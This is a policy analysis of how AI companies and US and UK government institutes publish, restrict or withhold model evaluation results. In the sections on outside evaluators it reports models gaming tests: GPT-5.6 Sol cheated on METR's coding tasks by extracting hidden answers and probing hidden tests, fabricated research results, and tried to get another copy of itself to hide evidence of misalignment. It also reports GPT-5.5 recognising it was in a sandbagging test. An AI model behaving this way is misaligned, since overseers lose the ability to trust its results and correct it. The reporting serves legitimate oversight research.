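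OpenAI says it will have third parties evaluate a model, but only if OpenAI itself decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". If those conditions are met, OpenAI must publish the "scope of testing performed". A line such as "tested by external experts" would probably meet this requirement too. Meta's framework involves external experts in risk assessment "where appropriate" and does not mention identifying them.

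Anthropic separately has outside reviewers assess its Risk Report, and they need not test the model. They receive a version with almost no redactions and publish their comments, including whether they think the public redactions are reasonable. Anthropic will not restrict what they publish, except for confidential information. Readers would presumably learn who the reviewers are from the published comments.

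But Anthropic only has to commission such a review when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Otherwise, Anthropic "will work toward" regular public reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's board, can also demand a review, but that review may be private.

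Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the judgement isn't always clear-cut. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) said in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier, lower threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

### Telling a government

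Until February 2026, Anthropic had the firmest promise of the six, because it covered a specific event and had no exceptions. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company said it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its baseline standard.

The four main sections of version 3.4 contain no equivalent promise. The nearest provision concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. If a model reaches that level, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat. The provision doesn't require Anthropic to tell policymakers which model reached the threshold. Anthropic deals with some of its legal duties in separate documents, so the government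 may still receive some information despite the loss of the voluntary promise.

Google DeepMind "aims to" inform governments, but only if three conditions hold. The model must have reached one of the company's Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The model must also pose an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and sharing the information must help the development of safe AI. If a model reaches the level for cyberattacks but Google DeepMind adds safeguards it considers adequate, the risk is no longer unmitigated, so the company need not aim to inform governments.

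OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, covers capabilities that create an unprecedented kind of severe threat. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to alert anyone outside the company when a model reaches it. xAI's policy on notifying law enforcement applies to an imminent and significantly harmful event, which might come long after a model has passed a danger threshold. Even then, the company only "may notify" law enforcement if it thinks this is warranted. Its draft framework of February 2025 had committed it to notify them "immediately".

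The table shows what the six companies promise. For every company except Anthropic, "No" means that neither METR's compilation nor the SaferAI study records such a promise.

| Company | Publish results | Name outside testers | Tell a government when a model reaches a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "Will", every three to six months, with redactions | No | No clause in the main sections; "will" until February 2026 |
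| OpenAI (December 2025) | "Will", for "major deployments" | No | No |
| Google DeepMind (December 2025) | No | No | "Aim to", if the risk is unmitigated and material |
| Meta (December 2025) | In part: model documentation, with little detail promised | No | No |
| Microsoft (December 2025) | "Will", with care over dangerous and commercial details | No | No |
| xAI (December 2025) | In part: evaluation results, with little detail promised | No | No: "may" report an imminent threat to law enforcement |

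### How the December 2025 study graded the promises

Stelling and colleagues adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped these under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the company does not mention the subject, 50% means it addresses the subject moderately with important gaps, and 90% means it covers the subject excellently and in comprehensive detail. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more checked the results for consistency across companies.

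Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers used criteria they describe as aspirational. They calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing clause on every criterion.

Scores for "transparency of evaluation results" varied much more. Anthropic scored highest, with 77%, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft with 64% each. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Cohere each scored 43%, while Meta, xAI, Amazon and G42 each scored 21%. Magic and Naver scored 0%.

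Anthropic's score combines two marks. The first, worth 85% of the total, is for sharing results with the people who should have them. Version 2.2 promised summaries for the public and staff, reports for the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the notice to the US government. The researchers gave this 90%. The second mark, worth 15%, is for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and Anthropic got zero, as did all the others. The calculation is:

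0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 0% = 76.5%, which rounds to 77%.

OpenAI got 75% for sharing, which becomes 64% when multiplied by 0.85. The researchers credited its promise to publish the factors behind major deployments and its employees' right to request summaries of test results, but marked it down because it did not promise to alert anyone about Critical capabilities. Microsoft got the same mark for its promise to publish and for apparently sharing substantial detail about its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum. Google DeepMind got 50% for its aim to inform governments, which becomes 43% after the same multiplication. The scale has no mark between 50% and 75%, so the 21-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from a single step in the grading.

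The score also combines promises made to different audiences. Cohere's framework commits it to publish documentation that includes evaluation results, whereas Google DeepMind's contains only a hedged aim to tell governments. Both got 43%, even though only Cohere has promised the public anything. The wording of a framework is therefore a better guide than its score to whether a company will publish its findings.

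Even a firm promise can score poorly. Amazon says it "will publish" information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, but it got only 25% for sharing. The promise does not specify what information, so a paragraph might satisfy it.

The criterion on transparency of results has very little effect on a company's overall score. It makes up a tenth of one half of the risk treatment heading, which is a quarter of the total, so a company that moved from 0% to 100% on it would gain only 1.25 points overall. A separate transparency criterion, also worth 1.25 points, covers reporting on risks and governance, and sharing information with governments and competitors. A company that disclosed nothing would lose at most 2.5 points out of 100 on these two criteria.

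### What the scores leave out, and what has changed

Stelling and colleagues graded companies on the promises in their frameworks and did not count system cards or research papers. A company therefore gets credit for promises it breaks, but none for disclosures it never promised. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to one in its framework. Some companies rank differently when they are scored on their actual conduct.

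The study also could not measure how good the promised processes were. A company can promise to publish every result of a test that is too easy to reveal a danger. The marks also depend on judgement, but the researchers published their quotations and reasons for all 780 pairs of company and criterion so readers can check them. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall but ranked much lower on transparency of results.

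Anthropic has made the most important change since then. The study graded version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and then revised four more times by 8 July. The 77% therefore applies to a policy that is no longer in force, and it isn't obvious whether the new one would score higher. Risk Reports are more detailed than the old summaries, and the promise not to restrict outside reviewers might earn some credit on the criterion where every company got zero. But notice to the US government is no longer in the main text. Anthropic has also weakened its promise about breaches of the policy. It used to promise that it "will also periodically release information" on internal reports of possible breaches. Now it "may" give public notice of confirmed breaches that involve a material safety risk.

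If a grader lowered Anthropic's mark for sharing from 90% to 75% and gave it 50% for non-interference, its new score would be 71%. In this illustration, a new freedom for reviewers would not fully make up for a one-step drop on sharing.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, viewed the rewrite favourably but with reservations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The reviewers hoped other companies would adopt such reports, but worried that some would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

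xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks while the SaferAI study was under way. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside red teams test its safeguards. Under the August version, the company "may" give such teams unredacted copies of what it publishes, which does not commit it to testing. Google DeepMind made several of its danger thresholds less precise and removed details of how it would monitor models after release. According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company clearly justified the changes, whereas Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length. Google and xAI had both promised in Seoul to disclose changes in their approach and explain them publicly. Google DeepMind's changes are harder to defend because it was revising a framework already in force, while xAI was finalizing a draft.

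## How much does the public learn about government testing?

In their frameworks, companies rarely promise to name outside testers. When the tester is a government body, the public can also learn about the testing if the government publishes its own report. American and British institutes have both tested unreleased models since 2024. The British institute published reports on named American models in 2026, but the American institute appears not to have published a report devoted to an American model since December 2024.

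### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. After the institute became CAISI, it renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements do not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described them as covering every major American frontier developer.

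Most of what the public knows about the agreements' terms comes from the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models and do related research with the companies, and some of the testing can take place in classified facilities. Staff from other agencies may join in, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also support "voluntary product improvements", which presumably means CAISI tells a company about a weakness and the company decides whether to fix it.

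The announcement does not cover how long CAISI has to test a model or whether it sees the final version. It also does not cover whether a company can review a report before CAISI publishes it, or whether CAISI needs the company's consent to publish. The agreements may cover these points, but none of the five appears to have been published.

In May, soon after the three new agreements were announced, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about them without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. NIST's list of CAISI news supports these accounts. On 4 June, its newest item was an evaluation of a Chinese model from the start of May, and it had no entry for the agreements.

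### More than 40 evaluations, at least seven reports

In May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then, it and its predecessor had published at least five reports. If each report counts as one evaluation, the public had seen about one in eight. The share could be somewhat higher, because one report covered several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI published two more reports in July 2026.

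| Model | Developer | Report | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Anthropic, US | November 2024, jointly with the UK institute | Tested before release, published after |
| o1 | OpenAI, US | December 2024, jointly with the UK institute | Tested before release, published after |
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | September 2025 | After release |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Evaluation of November 2025 | After release |
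| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | May 2026 | After release |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | July 2026 | After release |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026, jointly with UK AISI | One week after release |

Of the reports in the table, only the two from 2024 cover tests done before release. Each named the model and the institutes that tested it, and gave results. Both came out within about a month after the model's release, so the first customers did not have them, but people still deciding whether to use the model could read them.

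All five later reports are about Chinese "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. CAISI can usually download such a model and test it on its own servers, as it did with GLM-5.2, so it needs no agreement with the developer and is bound by no confidentiality terms. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the company's cooperation. This difference in access probably explains part of the pattern. Politics may explain some of the rest, since the administration told CAISI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to study Chinese models and publish evaluations where appropriate.

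The reports on Chinese models also include some results for American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One of the tests is ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the percentage of possible steps towards control of the program that it completes across all 41 cases. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. On a second test, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 came first with 70.5% and Mythos Preview second with 65.6%.

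The same report discloses some of the terms of testing. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, with "system-level" safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. It tested only versions that kept their trained tendency to refuse, so the scores may understate what the models could do without that training. The American government's measurements of Mythos Preview's hacking ability are public, with useful detail about the method, but they are in an appendix to a report on a Chinese competitor. The report doesn't say whether CAISI made any of these measurements before the American models came out.

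*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives less information about American models. The two institutes had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the report does not name them.

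This report also shows how much a government can publish about a hacking test without giving attackers instructions. It describes the simulated network, the number of attempts and the limit on how much text the model could process in each one. It also explains that a real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report gives 21.4%, so scores in the two reports may not be directly comparable.

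### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave security agencies and the Treasury 60 days to set up a classified benchmark for determining which systems are covered frontier models, and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered, give the government early access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the first trusted partners to receive it.

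The order does not require anyone to publish results, name the models tested or list the companies taking part. It mentions only AI developers and researchers as recipients of the assessments, which they receive "as appropriate". The government's access to a company's model is subject to "nondisclosure requirements". Depending on how officials write them, these could stop the government from publishing a finding. The order also states that this part should not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or approval before release. A company can therefore decline the test, and if it accepts, the public may never learn that the test took place.

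The order does not make entirely clear who decides how widely to share an assessment. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, understood it to give this decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The order gives the director "such a determination" just after a passage that covers both setting the threshold for covered models and sharing assessments. The phrase more naturally refers to the threshold, because the passage uses "determine" only for that. In practice the difference may be small, because the assessments come out of a classified process and an outsider would need clearance to see them in full.

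Companies and officials had 60 days to work out the details. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the framework was complete. A White House official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps. But Nolan reported that the government had not published the rules. The public therefore knows that a voluntary framework exists to measure whether models can carry out cyberattacks, but not what threshold a model must reach or how any model scored.

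In a letter of 3 August, five senators asked the administration what public standards it would use to restrict a model under the order, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could challenge a decision (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their request rests on the assumption, which seems reasonable, that the government could explain its rules without revealing the details of its tests.

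On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. The concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on both models four days later.

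CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer reported that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. The public learned what the government did, but had no test report to judge whether the danger justified it. A published finding would have helped both Anthropic's customers and safety researchers see whether the problem was likely to recur.

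### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the order. The story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and that CAISI was still evaluating models internally. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not address the halt directly, but said the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

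Some officials saw the halt as part of a struggle over who evaluates models. They had thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI supported CAISI in discussions with officials and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This support weakens the idea that the halt was simply a favour to the companies CAISI tests, though OpenAI may also prefer a civilian agency it already knows over the NSA.

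Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. In August Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked the commerce secretary to justify both the halt and the removal of documents about the testing agreements. The letters show that both members were alarmed, but they don't independently confirm the halt, because both cite press coverage for it.

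The halt was also less complete than some later accounts suggest. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August, though Budd had already asked in June. CAISI published at least two evaluations after the reported halt. Its report on GLM-5.2 has a cover date of 8 July but includes a market value from 17 July, so CAISI can't have finished it before then. The Kimi K3 report came out on 23 July, and the institutes updated it on 12 August. Scale AI's DualChem questions, which CAISI helped to build, followed in October.

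The evidence fits a narrower account: officials stopped or restricted some reports but allowed others about Chinese models. Even those reports may have lost some content. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had asked for such research. The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, hacking, the security of agents and safeguards against misuse, but has no section on propaganda or censorship.

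The halt probably deprived the public of less information about American models than headlines suggested, because CAISI had not been publishing separate reports on them. The greater loss may be that officials ended a way of informing the public that had existed since 2024, just as American models became capable enough for their test results to matter more.

### How independent is CAISSI?

No dedicated law defines the duties of CAISI, now CAISSI. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do so, but without such a law the administration can change the centre's leaders and tasks as it likes, and it has often done so. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributed this to officials' concern about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July,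 and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director.

In October, a Reuters story published by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report by the news site The Information. It said three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

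In an Associated Press report on 8 November, two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

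The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about CAISSI. It replied with a general statement that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would keep the United States in the lead. In that statement, it neither confirmed nor denied the new reporting line. But in The Information's account, a White House official explains why the change was needed, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the centre's leaders now work more closely with the White House.

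No one has produced an example of the White House changing a finding. The concern is what officials could do with findings the public never sees. If CAISI published its results on a regular schedule, outsiders might notice a missing report or a sudden change in method. When it publishes only occasionally, they cannot tell whether a report was suppressed or never planned.

The Associated Press contrasts government testing of AI models with car safety testing. The federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies inside and publishes the data, so a buyer can compare two cars without relying on either manufacturer. CAISI's testing gives the government comparable information about AI models, but a buyer choosing between two American models usually cannot see it.

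### Britain's dispute over access

UK AISI had a different problem at first, because it could not publish results without access to models. British ministers had presented the Bletchley summit of November 2023 as a breakthrough on government testing before release. In April 2024 the news site Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute access to their latest models before release. Google DeepMind was the only leading company that had come close to doing so.

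The Bletchley testing statement, which no company signed, set no deadline and listed no models, so a company could take months to negotiate access and still claim to support testing before release. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute over whether companies had broken a promise, because neither the institute nor the companies published a list of which models the institute had tested and when. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

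Access has remained vulnerable since then. The public learned of the reported 17-day interruption in September 2026 from the press. The following month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a partial list of models under evaluation, which was still more than the American government usually discloses.

### What UK AISI publishes

In February 2024, the institute said it would publish a selection of its results but withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. The policy does not require the institute to publish results for every model, or to announce that a withheld result exists.

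The UK AI Safety Institute's first set of results, in May 2024, covered five publicly available models and identified each only by a colour. Readers learned how well current models did as a group, but could not tell which company's model was easiest to misuse. They have the opposite problem when a system card names an outside tester but leaves out its findings, because they know which model was tested but not how it did.

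By 2026 UK AISI was naming models and explaining some of its choices. In a publication on open-weight models, it reported results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and said it had picked them because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight hacking model at release. It also said it intended to test Kimi K3 once Moonshot AI had published the model's files. Announcing a test in advance lets readers ask later what became of it. The same publication cites results from internal tests in 2025, so the institute sometimes holds results for months before publishing any of them.

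CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so readers can compare two governments' views of the same models. They can rarely do this for American models.

### The reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026, after Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations but before any general release.

The institute tested the model in simulated networks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary on the software security blog AppSec Adventures. The model could process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It performed better when allowed more tokens and was still improving at the limit. The results are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum, since an attacker with more money could run the model for longer.

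The test networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute did not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. It concluded that undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models. This happened quickly. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

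The institute also gave organisations practical advice, such as installing updates, controlling who has access to systems and keeping logs. A hospital's IT manager could follow this advice without knowing how any particular attack worked. The public learned from the report which model was tested, who tested it, how they tested it and what the method's limits were. Anthropic's customers would also have wanted to know what the company changed as a result, but Anthropic would be better placed than the institute to tell them.

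OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and UK AISI published its report on the model on 28 September. An organisation that adopted Astra in the first three weeks did so without an independent report from the institute. OpenAI may have had the findings much earlier, because testers normally tell the developer about a problem before they tell the public. The publication date is therefore weak evidence about whether the test influenced the release.

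Some delay in publishing findings is defensible, because if testers find a way round a safeguard, the company needs time to fix the flaw before they describe it. But this doesn't explain why a government would have to wait before saying that it had tested a model. A one-line notice on the day of release could give the test dates and the version tested, with the findings to follow.

### Who can stop a report?

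The White House can stop CAISI from publishing, if the accounts of June 2026 are right. The commerce secretary presumably can too, because the centre belongs to his department. The centre also cannot publish results from the classified benchmark unless the government declassifies them. A company may also have a veto, but that depends on agreements the public cannot read.

British ministers probably have the final say over UK AISI's reports, because the institute is part of a government department. No case of a minister blocking a report is publicly known, though a successful veto might well stay secret. The institute's policy does not give companies a formal veto, but the institute withholds proprietary information, so a company can object that a particular detail is proprietary. A company can also exert influence less directly, by supplying its next model late or not at all.

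The American government can also affect British reports. Most of the models UK AISI would like to test come from American companies, and if a company withholds a model at Washington's request, the institute has no test results to publish. If access had not resumed after the 17 days in September, the institute could have had little new to publish about American models, even without changing its publication policy.

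Money explains some of the difference between the two countries. Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and said that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press counted only CAISI's regular $10 million and found a ratio of eight to one. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The American side also showed little sign of rapid growth. According to a NIST (2026) staffing page updated on 30 September, neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the team that manages agreements with companies was hiring.

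A larger staff can find more problems and write more reports. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer weaknesses, or the companies may have agreed not to publish them. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the agreements or CAISI's own reports.

CAISI had enough staff to test Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and to publish their scores beside GLM-5.2's. It could have published the same figures in a short report on each American model at very little extra cost, so lack of money does not explain which models it chose to report on.

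## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish?

METR and Apollo Research are private organisations, so no minister or White House official controls what they publish. But they test unreleased models under agreements that usually give the company that built the model some control over the report. How much control varies by agreement. OpenAI has published more of the wording of its agreements than most companies have, so much of the detail below comes from OpenAI.

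### The usual terms

A company gives the evaluator access to the model over the internet for a limited time. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. To test for deception, evaluators also want the model's "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says METR and Apollo have used chains of thought in the company's evaluations since GPT-5.

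Access to a model's reasoning can change what an evaluator finds. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, by letting it understand that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its deployment or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew this was a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. A model may behave well because it knows it is being tested. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the reassuring result that the model didn't sandbag.

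OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, either in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. The company says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the results. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early, informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which supplied computing credits and some non-public access but made no formal commitment to continue. An evaluator that needs access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, even if the developer doesn't pay it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

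Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, an evaluator may use its findings for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first review and approve the publication in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers with them. A model stops being "non-public" once OpenAI releases it, but an evaluator that waits for the release still needs written approval to publish. A less restrictive excerpt exempts academic results obtained from a generally available version, and most of its restrictions end after two years.

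One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's or Apollo's own contract may differ.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators who test a released model on their own can publish freely, but that results from testing before release need prior approval. OpenAI also has the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report appear in its system card.

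METR has tried a different arrangement, assessing a company instead of a single model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Because METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, a company can't avoid scrutiny of an internal model simply by not releasing it, though it can still decline to take part.

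### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before OpenAI deployed the model. For the evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire on risk.

METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests that would score it.

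METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

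OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own system card, according to R&D World. METR added the comparison with other models, the examples and the effect on the measurement. A summary could have accurately reported 11.3 hours as the result of METR's standard method without telling readers that METR did not trust the number. But it would be unfair to assume OpenAI would have done this. A month earlier, it had urged evaluators to report such problems and praised METR for showing that a 13-hour estimate for GPT-5.4 fell to about 6 hours once reviewers excluded the cheating.

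A company's summary would also be unlikely to include METR's interpretation. METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and would probably also have detected something worse. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR concluded that ordinary tests before release can't rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

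METR discloses at the start of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

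That right might have covered METR's main conclusion, which was that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR had no reliable time-horizon estimate, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were still private, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion.

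### What the missing promise implies

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies in December 2025 and gave them all zero for non-interference, because none had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference or suppression. The grades cover only written promises, so they don't show whether companies suppress reports. OpenAI had made no such promise, but METR says the company did not interfere with the conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

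METR's statement is weaker evidence because the post it appeared in needed OpenAI's approval. But OpenAI left in the passages about the cheating, the attempts at concealment and its own power to block conclusions, which makes METR's account more credible.

The absence of complaints from evaluators is weak evidence of whether companies veto publication, because a contract with confidential terms could stop an evaluator from mentioning a veto. Evaluators may also choose to hold back. METR and its partner Redwood Research investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

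If a company promised not to interfere, silence would be easier to interpret, since blocking a report would break that promise. Evaluators can also help by listing their work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give any formal assessment, so readers of that entry know not to count Apollo's involvement as an endorsement.

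### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company and follow how it builds and uses its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September. Both promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said this access would include observing training, speaking with staff and examining how the company deploys models.

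Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed.

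Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. But a fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Details of a training method, for instance, might help a competitor and also explain why a model learned to deceive.

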